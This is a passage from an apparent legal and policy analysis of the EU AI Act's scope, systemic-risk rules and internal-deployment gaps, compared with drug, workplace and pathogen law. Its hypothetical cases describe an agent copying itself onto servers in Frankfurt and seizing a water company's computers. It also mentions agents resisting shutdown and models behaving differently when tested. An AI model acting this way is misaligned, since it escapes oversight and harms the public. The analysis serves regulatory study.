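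The Act also displaces some national law. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act authorises them to. The Act expressly allows stricter national laws on employers' use of AI and on police use of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These permissions work like a list of matters reserved to member states, so a member state might struggle to regulate other systems that the Act does not cover. But recitals do not bind courts as articles do, and data protection, consumer and product safety law still apply.

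### What Article 2 excludes

Article 2 takes several things out of the Act, including:

- AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes"
- AI systems and models that exist "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development"
- research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions
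- open-source AI systems, unless they are high-risk, fall under a prohibition, or have to meet the Act's transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes

The research exclusion covers both a system and its output. If a university trained a model on viral proteins purely for science, the university would have no duties under the Act, no matter how useful the model might be to someone designing a pathogen.

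The open-source exclusion applies only to AI systems. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights avoids some paperwork, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

Cars and aircraft mostly follow their own safety laws, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery into the same group. To avoid a gap, the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

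### The high-risk list

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The employment area, for example, includes systems intended to filter job applications. Providers of the listed systems (the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name) must manage risks, test the systems and make human oversight possible. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, is high-risk under a separate rule.

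The Act's high-risk list covers a use only if the provider intends it. A general-purpose agent that its provider never meant for hiring is not high-risk, although a customer who turns it into hiring software takes on the provider's duties. The list also omits some uses within the areas it covers. Its critical infrastructure entry includes digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemicals. An agent that misreads a sensor at a chemical plant and kills 60 people would not be on the list, though it might still be high-risk as a safety component of the plant's pressure equipment.

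Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. One of four conditions must apply:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement
- it does preparatory work for a decision

Software that sorts job applications by language could probably use this exemption, but software that ranks the applicants could not, because it profiles people and a system that does that is always high-risk. The provider first decides whether the exemption applies, and must document that decision and register the system. National authorities can ask for the documents, but nobody has to approve the exemption before the system goes on sale.

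The list has little practical effect yet. The main duties for the uses in Annex III were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national regulators were not ready, so the omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for safety components in products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 could therefore sell it unchanged for years without having to meet the duties.

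### Adding a use to the list

Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III by delegated act, without a new law. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The use must fall within one of the annex's eight areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed.

The Commission has to weigh eleven criteria, including how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it, whether anyone can reverse the harm, what benefits the system brings and whether existing law already deals with the problem. One criterion covers "significant concerns" about harm that has not yet happened, so the Commission does not have to wait for an accident.

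This is more power than any agency has under the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois, where adding a catastrophic risk almost certainly takes a new statute. The Commission could probably add chemical plants, since they fit under critical infrastructure. But an agent that trains other AI models fits none of the eight areas, and adding a ninth would take legislation. The Commission's first report on whether to add an area is not due until August 2028.

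The Commission can also remove a use, but only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

### The new prohibitions

Article 5 bans certain practices, such as social scoring. The omnibus added two bans, one on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026.

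The bans followed a public scandal. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The Commission's original omnibus proposal of November 2025 did not include the bans, and legislators added them during the negotiations. The recitals refer to the "proliferation" of nudification apps and an "urgent need" for a prohibition, but do not mention Grok. Such apps had existed for years, so the scandal probably explains the timing better than the technology does.

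The bans cover tools made to produce this material. They also cover any system that users can foreseeably and repeatedly use to make it without significant technical changes, if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Filters, refusal training and monitoring for abuse can all count as precautions. In effect, this is a duty of care for one kind of misuse, and the drafting is also relevant to other kinds.

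Legislators could have prohibited models that help novices make pathogens. Instead, the Act addresses that danger through its rules on general-purpose models. The maximum fine for breaking those rules is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for a prohibited practice is generally €35 million or 7 percent.

### The open definition of systemic risk

The rules for general-purpose models apply regardless of what the provider intends. They cover systemic risk, which Article 3 defines partly by the harm it could do to society or to people's health, safety or rights. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

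The definition has no casualty threshold and doesn't require a single incident, so it could cover a gradual loss of human influence or thousands of small frauds. It less clearly covers the pharmacy accident, in which agents repeat a false message and insulin deliveries stop. Much weaker models can also repeat false messages, so a provider could argue that the danger is not specific to advanced models.

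The duty to report accidents is wider than the definition of systemic risk. The provider of a systemic-risk model must report "serious incidents", which include any death that an AI system causes directly or indirectly. The pharmacy deaths would seem to qualify even though no agent evaded control. The American state laws would not require a report.

The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that the Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting this test, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that is just as capable, and can raise or lower the threshold. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the official in charge could only have raised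 its thresholds.

A specialised protein model would still fall outside these rules, because it is not general-purpose.

#### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks for every such model:

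- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

Signatories of the Code must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code suggests some to consider, such as major accidents and concentration of power. None of the American lists has an equivalent, so a company that followed only SB 53 could stop after checking the listed dangers.

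Companies look for new systemic risks themselves, and they have some reason not to search very hard, because finding one means more tests and perhaps a delayed release. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can partly correct for this weakness by comparing companies. If three developers report a danger and a fourth with a similar model doesn't, the office can ask the fourth why.

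Companies also do not have to sign the code, and Meta declined to in 2025. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. The omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU, on the ground that codes have only limited legal effect.

Enforcement has barely begun. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the AI Office had no formal powers to investigate or punish violations until 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

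### Models used inside the company

The EU Act, unlike SB 53, does not expressly mention a developer's internal use of its own models. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes whether the Act covers such use as an open question. The answer matters because internal use can last for months. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it.

The case for coverage starts with the Act's definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union". A company that gives its engineers in Dublin an unreleased coding agent seems to do this. The Act also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a company that runs a research agent abroad and sends the results to its European staff.

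But these arguments concern AI systems, and bringing a coding agent within the Act achieves little by itself because coding agents are not on the high-risk list. The relevant duties, such as testing for loss of control, apply to models, and Article 2 covers general-purpose models only when a company places them on the EU market.

Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The recital makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that do not affect people's rights and are not essential to providing a product or service to others. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) limits this exception to models without systemic risk. On this reading, the frontier model in Dublin has to meet all the duties.

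There is also a good case against coverage. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* reads the Act more narrowly, as regulating only models placed on the EU market. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they are placed on the market, and Article 2 excludes development work before release. Pistillo concedes that stretching "placing on the market" to include a company's own use strains the phrase's natural meaning and leaves little difference between it and "putting into service". The broader reading therefore depends heavily on a recital, and a court would not let a recital override an article.

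A company might also claim the exclusion for scientific research. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that this exclusion is narrow, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. EU chemicals law makes a similar distinction and limits the term "scientific research" to controlled work on a laboratory scale. Under the Act's distinction, a model that helps to build the company's next commercial model would count as research aimed at a product.

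The broader reading seems stronger when staff in the EU use an agent for their ordinary work, and weaker when engineers are still experimenting with the model. The Commission could clarify its guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The answer matters less if the company later releases the model. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use, and signatories of the Code promise to continue developing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. But the AI Office might struggle to enforce that promise before the release, and it may have no power over a model that never reaches the market.

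Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 raised the question in practice. The Decoder reported that the Commission was examining the implications under EU law. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic's Mythos*, the AI Office can gain some oversight of such a model before release if the developer plans to launch it in the EU. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that Anthropic had invited the EU's cybersecurity agency to use Mythos, but the agency still did not have access by 1 July.

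### A hospital attack and an escaped agent

Suppose a gang pays for an agent built on a leading commercial model and directs it, step by step, to break into hospitals in Lyon and lock their patient records. The Act's high-risk list and prohibitions would not apply, because neither includes hacking. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but apart from the new bans on sexual images, the concept matters mainly for systems already on the high-risk list.

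The rules on models work much better here. The provider would have had to assess and reduce the risk of serious cyberattacks before release. That duty would apply even though the gang was directing the agent. Under the American state laws, the gang's involvement might take the attack outside the definition of catastrophic risk. If a patient died, the provider would have to report a serious incident. The AI Office could investigate the provider and fine it if its precautions were inadequate, though the attack itself would not prove that the provider had broken the law. Ordinary criminal law would apply to the gang.

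If the gang had used a model below the threshold, the Act would require little more from the provider than documentation and a copyright policy, unless the Commission had designated the model as a systemic risk.

Suppose an American company uses an agent to run its experiments and has no plans to sell the agent or its model. To keep an experiment going, the agent copies itself onto rented servers in Frankfurt. It then takes over a German water company's computers for extra computing power, and the water supply fails.

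The European Commission confirms that the Act's definitions cover AI agents. This agent is not high-risk, though, because Annex III lists systems *intended* as safety components in the water supply, and nobody intended this one for use there. Its model easily fits the definition of systemic risk. The Code lists loss of control as a systemic risk and the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

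The outcome then depends on whether the company placed the model on the EU market. If its engineers in Dublin were using the agent, recital 97 offers a good argument that it did. In that case, a company that had signed the Code would have to report the disruption within two days, and the AI Office could evaluate the model and demand further precautions.

If all the engineers were in California, the Act probably would not apply, even though the damage happened in Germany. The developer did not supply the agent for use in the EU, and it would be odd to say that the water company "used" the agent's output. A developer could therefore avoid the Act by keeping its most dangerous model away from its European staff, at least until it wanted to release the model in the EU.

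General law would fill only part of this gap. From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive will treat software as a product, a point on which American courts still disagree. But the directive covers only products that a company has put on the market or into service, so the victims would face the same difficulty. They could still sue for negligence under German law if they could trace the agent to its developer.

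### National security exclusions

The AI Act's exclusion for national security has a basis in the EU's founding treaty, under which national security remains the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Defence has separate, more intergovernmental procedures, and according to the Act's recitals, international law is a better framework for weapons.

The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. This is broader than the treaty required. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that EU privacy law could still apply when governments ordered telecoms companies to keep or hand over data for national security reasons. The AI Act's wording makes a similar ruling unlikely.

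However, the military exclusion names only AI *systems*, while the exclusions for research and pre-market development name both systems and models. A company that sells a general-purpose model commercially therefore keeps its duties for that model even if a defence ministry also buys it. A model built only for an army would be a harder case, since it might never reach the market.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention excludes national defence entirely because the Council's founding statute puts defence outside its remit. States may also choose not to apply the convention to national security, on the understanding that they still respect international human rights law and their own democratic institutions. The EU Act's national security exclusion has no such condition, though most of the same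 human rights obligations bind EU members anyway.

In the United States, a White House budget office memorandum from April 2025 sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI but exempts AI that forms part of a "national security system". The reason is a division of labour. Under federal information-security law, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies oversee these systems themselves, and Congress could change that with an ordinary statute. The law's definition covers intelligence, weapons and military command, but not routine business such as payroll. (The state frontier laws have a related exclusion for lawful federal activity.)

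| | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention | US federal agency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the exclusion | Treaty leaves national security to member states | Statute excludes defence; states keep discretion over national security | Defence and intelligence agencies oversee their own systems |
| Law that still applies | Human rights law, the laws of war, national law | The same, with human rights law written into the exclusion | Constitution, the laws of war, the agencies' own policies |
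| System with civil and military uses | Covered, except for its military use | Covered for its civil uses | Covered when it is not part of a national security system |

If a company sells an army and a mountain rescue service the same software for finding people in drone footage, the software must comply with whatever rules the EU AI Act sets for its civil use, but the army's own use is exempt. If the company designed the software only for the army and the police later borrow it to watch a football crowd, the Act applies from then on, and the police must make sure the software complies. The Act does not treat ordinary policing as national security, but the line is hard to draw in counter-terrorism, where the same officers may do both.

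The law that remains is better at addressing harm to particular people than at preventing loss of control. The European Court of Human Rights can rule against a surveillance programme, as it did in 2021 over Britain's bulk interception of communications. The laws of war require many states to check that a new weapon is lawful before they use it. But neither human rights law nor the laws of war require an army to test whether an AI agent resists shutdown, or to tell an outside regulator when one escapes.

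Governments have good reason to keep such tests secret, since a published list of a military system's faults would help an enemy. That justifies exempting armies from publishing the results. It is a weaker reason to exempt them from testing, because a government inspector with security clearance could check the tests in secret.

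## How drug, workplace and pathogen laws treat unlisted hazards

American law had to deal with incomplete lists of hazards long before AI. Dealers sold drugs that were not on any schedule, workers died from hazards that no safety standard covered, and biologists learned to build and alter organisms that the government controls by name. Each field now has a more general rule that supplements or replaces the list, and there is some evidence of how well these rules work.

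### Drugs that resemble a listed drug

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 lists drugs, mostly by name, in five schedules. The government can add a drug after a scientific evaluation, and since 1984 it has been able to add one temporarily on 30 days' notice. But a chemist can slightly alter a listed drug and sell a compound that has much the same effect but is not on any schedule. By the end of 2024, the European Union Drugs Agency was monitoring more than 1,000 new psychoactive substances.

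Under the Federal Analogue Act of 1986, courts treat some unlisted drugs as if they were on schedule I, the strictest schedule. The drug must have a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug on schedule I or II. It must also have a similar or stronger effect on the central nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. The Act applies only if the seller intends people to consume the drug. It does not define "substantially similar", so expert witnesses argue about the chemistry and a jury decides.

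The Supreme Court considered the Act in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden supplied a Virginia video store with "bath salts", powders that he compared to cocaine and crystal meth. According to the Court's opinion, he often labelled them "not for human consumption" or stated that they contained no listed drugs or analogues. The trial judge did not require the jury to find that he knew the powders were controlled, and it convicted him on nine counts.

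The Court unanimously held that the instructions were wrong and sent the case back to the appeals court. Prosecutors must prove that a dealer knew either that the substance was controlled or which features made it an analogue. The Court also rejected McFadden's argument that the Act would be too vague without a stricter test, partly because a knowledge requirement reduces vagueness.

That requirement protects people who could not have known they were breaking the law, but makes the Act harder to enforce. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015) predicted that convictions for modified drugs might become more difficult. But labels like McFadden's may help prosecutors, since a dealer who borrows the Analogue Act's wording has probably heard of it.

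An AI law could likewise cover risks "substantially similar" to those on its list. This might include an ordinary bomb that kills 60 people, because it resembles the listed weapons. It would not include the pharmacy accident, which resembles nothing on the list.

### The British ban

The United Kingdom also controlled drugs by listing them, under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. Each time the government banned existing drugs, slightly different ones appeared, and it wanted to end this cycle. Its Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since May 2016, reversed the rule for unlisted substances. Supplying any substance that can produce a psychoactive effect is now illegal unless the substance is exempt. The exemptions include alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs that the 1971 Act already controls.

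The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that open sales had largely ended. In the Act's first six months, police counted 332 retailers that had stopped selling the substances and 31 specialist shops that had closed. There had been about 270 prosecutions and 170 sentences by the time of the review. Use fell considerably among adults, mainly because fewer people aged 16 to 24 took the drugs.

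The ban was less effective where sales were already hidden. Street dealers became the main source of the drugs, and use in prisons stayed high or rose. New substances also kept appearing. The Home Office suggests that chemists still had reason to avoid the 1971 Act's heavier penalties, and that many were designing drugs to get around other countries' laws. The ban took effect nationwide at once, so the review could not compare places with and without it.

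The government still needed a list after the general ban. By November 2017, it had moved 30 named drugs and a family of synthetic cannabinoids onto the 1971 Act's list, which carries heavier penalties and makes possession a crime. The 2016 Act let officials stop sales while they gathered evidence about a particular drug.

Temporarily listing a drug under the 1971 Act can also weaken controls on it in prisons. The 2016 Act makes possession a crime only in prisons and other places of custody. A temporary listing takes the drug out of the 2016 Act but does not ban possession anywhere. A minister rejected expert advice to list several drugs temporarily, because prisoners could then have possessed them without committing the 2016 Act offence.

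Some defendants argued that nitrous oxide was exempt as a medicine or fell outside the definition because it was not psychoactive, but the Court of Appeal rejected both arguments. A new compound is illegal immediately, but prosecutors need laboratory evidence, so it may take time to bring anyone to trial for selling it.

### Workplace hazards without a standard

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets the government write standards for particular hazards, but it also contains a general duty clause. Employers must keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses this clause where no specific standard applies. It must prove four things:

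- the employer exposed its employees to a hazard
- the employer or its industry recognised the hazard
- the hazard was causing or likely to cause death or serious harm
- a feasible precaution would have removed the hazard or materially reduced it

OSHA must also show that the employer knew, or should have known, about the dangerous conditions.

Workplace heat shows how much the clause can do without a standard. Government researchers first recommended a federal heat standard in 1972. OSHA proposed one in August 2024 but had taken no further action since the comment period closed in October 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) Regulation of Employee Exposure to Heat* (2026). Official figures show 48 workplace heat deaths in 2024, but OSHA thinks such figures miss many cases.

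In the meantime, OSHA has cited employers for heat under the general duty clause, at least 348 times between 1986 and 2023. A national campaign that began in April 2022 produced 5,038 inspections by June 2024. These led to 736 warning letters and 56 citations under the clause, or about one citation for every 90 inspections. Some employers were no doubt protecting their workers properly, but the number of letters suggests that OSHA often saw a danger it did not think it could prove.

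The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's *Secretary of Labor v. A.H. Sturgill Roofing, Inc.* shows why proof is difficult. In August 2012, a 60-year-old temporary worker collapsed on his first day with an Ohio roofing company. His body temperature was 105.4°F, and he died three weeks later of complications from heat stroke. OSHA cited the company, and a judge upheld the citation.

In 2019 the commission, which reviews such decisions, rejected OSHA's case. It found that the heat had reached at most the lowest warning level on the weather service's chart, for two hours, and that OSHA had not shown this was dangerous. OSHA also had not specified what the company should have done beyond the rest breaks, shade and light first-day duties it already provided. One commissioner dissented. The chairman went further than the majority and called "excessive heat" an "open-ended, moving target"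 that gave employers too little notice of their obligations.

A heat standard would let OSHA establish once, after public comment, when heat is dangerous and what employers must do. Without one, OSHA must prove both in each case under the general duty clause, usually with expert witnesses. The clause works better for hazards with well-documented remedies. Mondaq's *Workplace Violence and Heat Stress* gives the example of violence against health-care workers, which the commission broadly recognises as a hazard and employers can reduce with concrete precautions.

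Seven states have written their own heat rules, beginning with Minnesota's for indoor work. California has protected outdoor workers, including farm workers, since 2005. These states could act because the 1970 Act displaces state law only on issues for which a federal standard is in effect, and there is still no federal heat standard. States with approved safety programmes may also exceed federal standards.

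A general duty can also acquire carve-outs. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld a citation against SeaWorld for letting trainers work too close to killer whales during shows. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented, arguing that Congress had not given OSHA the power to change familiar sports and entertainments. OSHA accepted this reasoning in *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025), where it proposes to stop applying the clause to inherently risky professional activities if removing the hazard would fundamentally alter them.

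OSHA estimates that the change would affect only about 1,500 employees, but the proposal does not define its key terms and names affected industries only as examples. If Congress put a general duty on AI developers, the developers could ask for a similar exception by arguing that unpredictable behaviour is inherent in frontier research.

### Pathogens that no list names

Federal rules control who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, which the rules list by name. The National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) explains why a list of names has become harder to apply. Organisms vary naturally and scientists modify them, so regulators have to decide how much an organism can change before its name no longer fits. DNA synthesis lets people build an organism from its genetic sequence, which makes it unclear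 how much of a listed agent someone can make before the rules apply. Synthesis could also produce a dangerous organism unrelated to any on the list.

Regulating by function would avoid these problems, but it would require software that could tell from a genetic sequence whether an organism would be dangerous. The council's committee concluded in 2010 that this was not possible and would not be for the foreseeable future. Danger depends on how an organism interacts with its host and surroundings. It also comes in degrees, while a legal rule needs a clear boundary. The committee thought the only reliable guide was "actual experience with that agent".

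The committee also warned that software able to predict which organisms are dangerous could help someone design them. It estimated that good predictions might be decades away, but biological AI models have improved greatly since 2010. Good predictions may therefore come sooner, which would make the warning more important.

The committee described a more modest alternative that would keep the list but define each agent by its genetic sequence. Software would compare a new sequence with those of listed agents and their close relatives, so a company selling synthetic DNA could tell whether an order was covered. A sequence of concern outside the list could receive a "yellow flag", which would prompt safety precautions without making it a select agent. The committee thought both ideas feasible but did not recommend adopting them, because it had not studied their costs.

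Classifying agents by genetic sequence would make the boundaries of the list clearer but would still miss an entirely new organism. The committee thought known agents and modified versions of them were a much more likely threat than a new one.

In July 2026, the White House adopted a policy that regulates research funding by outcome. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways. Earlier oversight policies relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). The new policy can cover research on an unlisted organism, though it still relies on a list of outcomes.

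Even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear that vague wording in the new rules will make it harder to know which studies the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). A funding ban also does little about research that companies fund themselves. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative urges Congress to close the same gap in a new federal policy on screening DNA orders.

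Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that under the July policy, an interagency group will monitor developments in AI and biology, including research done entirely on computers. The policy does not ban using AI in hazardous biological projects.

### Costs of the general rules

| Rule | Legal certainty | Speed | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
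| US Analogue Act | A jury decides whether a drug is similar enough | Applies to a new drug immediately | Prosecutors must prove similarity and knowledge |
| UK Psychoactive Substances Act | Clearer, with some disputes over effects and exemptions | Applies immediately, but trials may wait for laboratory tests | Ended most open sales; hidden supply continued |
| General duty clause | Employers may not know what the clause requires | Applies immediately, but the Sturgill case took over six years | OSHA must prove the hazard and a remedy each time |
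| 2026 research policy | Scientists dispute what the wording covers | Applies without waiting for a new pathogen to be listed | Depends mainly on federal funding |

All four rules can cover a new hazard before anyone lists it. The two American rules with a long record in court lose some of this advantage because the government has to prove so much in each case. The British ban is easier to apply because it is so broad.

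An AI law could not easily copy the breadth of the British ban. Few lawful products are meant to alter people's moods, so the list of British exemptions is short, and the Home Office found no evidence that the ban had harmed exempt trades. General-purpose AI models have far too many legitimate uses for legislators to ban them and then exempt each use.

The Analogue Act's test would also be hard to apply to AI models. Chemists can compare two molecules, even if they disagree about how similar they are. But two models with the same design can behave very differently after different training, and a model can become more dangerous when someone connects it to new tools. So an AI law would have to compare what models can do rather than how they are designed. Courts might accept a looser test for AI, and not demand the same proof of knowledge, because the frontier laws impose civil penalties while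 drug dealers face prison.

OSHA can learn from many similar accidents. If it loses a heat case, it can bring another with better evidence, and a state can write a rule based on years of injuries. But regulators may not get a second chance after an AI catastrophe. A duty limited to "recognized" hazards would also offer little protection against a danger that nobody had identified. Frontier AI would be easier to oversee in one respect, because it involves only a few companies, while OSHA oversees millions of workplaces.

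Pathogen research is the closest comparison to AI, since in both fields the worst accidents could be enormous and detailed knowledge of the danger could help an attacker. But unlike a pathogen, an AI model may change its behaviour because it is being tested. Researchers who alter an organism also usually have some idea of the property they are trying to produce, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. A developer's research plan might therefore give no sign of the danger, so a rule based on outcomes would have to require tests during and after training.

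## Whether public attention explains what the lists cover

Most of the lists of subjects that federal drafters would leave to the states include child safety, and none include loss of control. A common explanation is that legislators act on familiar dangers and overlook new ones.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) proposes a mechanism that could produce this pattern. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When a frightening story spreads, some people believe it because others seem to, and some who doubt it stay quiet to avoid disapproval. Each expression of concern makes the danger easier to recall, which produces more concern. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade, and the people who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs".

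One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste. Within a few months in the late 1970s, the story made Americans much more afraid of waste sites. They say scientists later found the alleged health hazards essentially unfounded. They think such episodes help explain why some American safety rules cost $100,000 for each life saved and others cost more than $10 million, though other scholars have questioned the data behind such comparisons.

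The theory predicts that legislators will list a danger with memorable victims and omit an equally serious one without them. A new danger can also start a cascade, so this prediction differs from the claim that familiar risks get listed and novel ones do not. In 1998, for example, European consumers strongly opposed genetically altered food, while most Americans were fairly relaxed about it.

### Counting risks in federal and state documents

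The largest relevant study uses AGORA, an archive of AI laws, bills and policies run by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Researchers at MIT had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, score the archive's documents on 24 risks. For each risk, the model recorded whether a document omitted it, mentioned it briefly or described specific measures against it, usually in at least a paragraph. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analyses the scores for 684 proposed and enacted federal documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026.

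The accuracy checks were limited. The researchers chose the model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, warns that the model tends to overstate coverage where a document uses governance language. A note in its *AI Governance Map* adds that the model misinterpreted "governance failure", which ranked second in the federal count with 267 documents. A systematic validation study was still under way when the initiative released results from a March 2026 snapshot of the archive.

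In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) hand-coded a much smaller set of documents, the reports of 18 state committees set up to study AI. They counted every risk that a report mentioned, however briefly. Both studies used the same MIT list of risks, so their results can be compared.

| Risk | Federal documents that mention it (of 684) | Federal documents with specific measures | State reports that mention it (of 18) |
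|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 16% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 44% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 | 16% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | 61% |
| Toxic content | 38 | 17 | 27% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 0% |
| Interactions among several AI agents | 9 | 1 | 0% |

The bottom two rows support the claim that novel risks get left out. AI pursuing its own goals is the category closest to loss of control, but 123 federal documents mention a separate category, dangerous capabilities, that also includes models that copy themselves. Only nine documents mention risks from several agents interacting, so a few mistakes in coding the documents could change that figure a lot. But experts in a separate MIT survey judged several industries highly vulnerable to this risk, which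 suggests that it isn't neglected simply because it is small.

The rest of the table fits the theory less well. Security flaws in AI systems rank first in the federal documents, though they rarely cause a public scandal. Toxic content includes child sexual abuse material and harmful advice from chatbots, yet it appears in exactly as many federal documents as AI pursuing its own goals. The categories may be part of the reason, since the one for fraud also covers humiliating or sexual images of real people.

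Federal and state officials also seem to worry about different things. Federal documents mention weapons and cyberattacks more often than discrimination, while state reports mention discrimination almost four times as often as weapons and cyberattacks. If national news coverage determined what officials wrote about, federal and state documents should rank these risks more similarly. The difference makes more sense if officials write about what their own government does, since the federal government handles defence and the states run schools, police forces and benefits offices. The comparison is rough, because a bill and a committee report have different purposes.

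The state committees were not especially fearful of AI. Migineishvili and colleagues scored how fully each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas. For government services, benefits scored 30 out of 36 and risks 21. No committee mentioned any risk for agriculture. The committees also discussed some risks much less than researchers do. Of the research publications in MIT's database of AI risks, 48 percent discuss AI pursuing its own goals, but none of the 18 reports do. Some gap was inevitable because the database contains only works that set out to classify risks.

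### State bills on chatbots, deepfakes and frontier models

State legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Many of these bills would barely affect AI companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counts only bills that could create duties for private companies. It finds 210 in 2025, of which 20 passed.

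Chatbot laws are the best evidence that public attention explains what the lists cover. The Future of Privacy Forum links legislators' interest in chatbots to court cases and incidents in which chatbots allegedly encouraged suicidal thoughts in young people. California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* reports that legislators introduced more than 100 chatbot bills in the first half of 2026 and passed 14 (Brennen 2026). Republicans controlled eight of the states that acted and Democrats controlled six. Companion chatbots are very new, so these laws contradict the claim that legislators ignore novel risks. They fit the attention theory well because the alleged victims were children whose stories were easy to remember.

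Deepfake laws are harder to interpret. Many states have laws against AI-made sexual images of children, and Brennen found both parties increasingly passing laws on intimate images made without consent. Such images attract a lot of publicity, but they are also a new form of an old offence, so legislators may simply have been updating their criminal codes.

The record on discrimination goes against the theory. State committees mentioned discrimination more often than any other risk, but Brennen describes a "near total collapse" in 2026 of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination. Attention to a risk evidently does not guarantee a law, at least when many ordinary businesses would have to comply.

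States have passed far fewer laws on frontier models than on chatbots. By July 2026, only Illinois had passed a full frontier safety bill that year, and Connecticut had adopted just the whistleblower protections. But of the five states where the Future of Privacy Forum found such bills in 2025, three now have laws.

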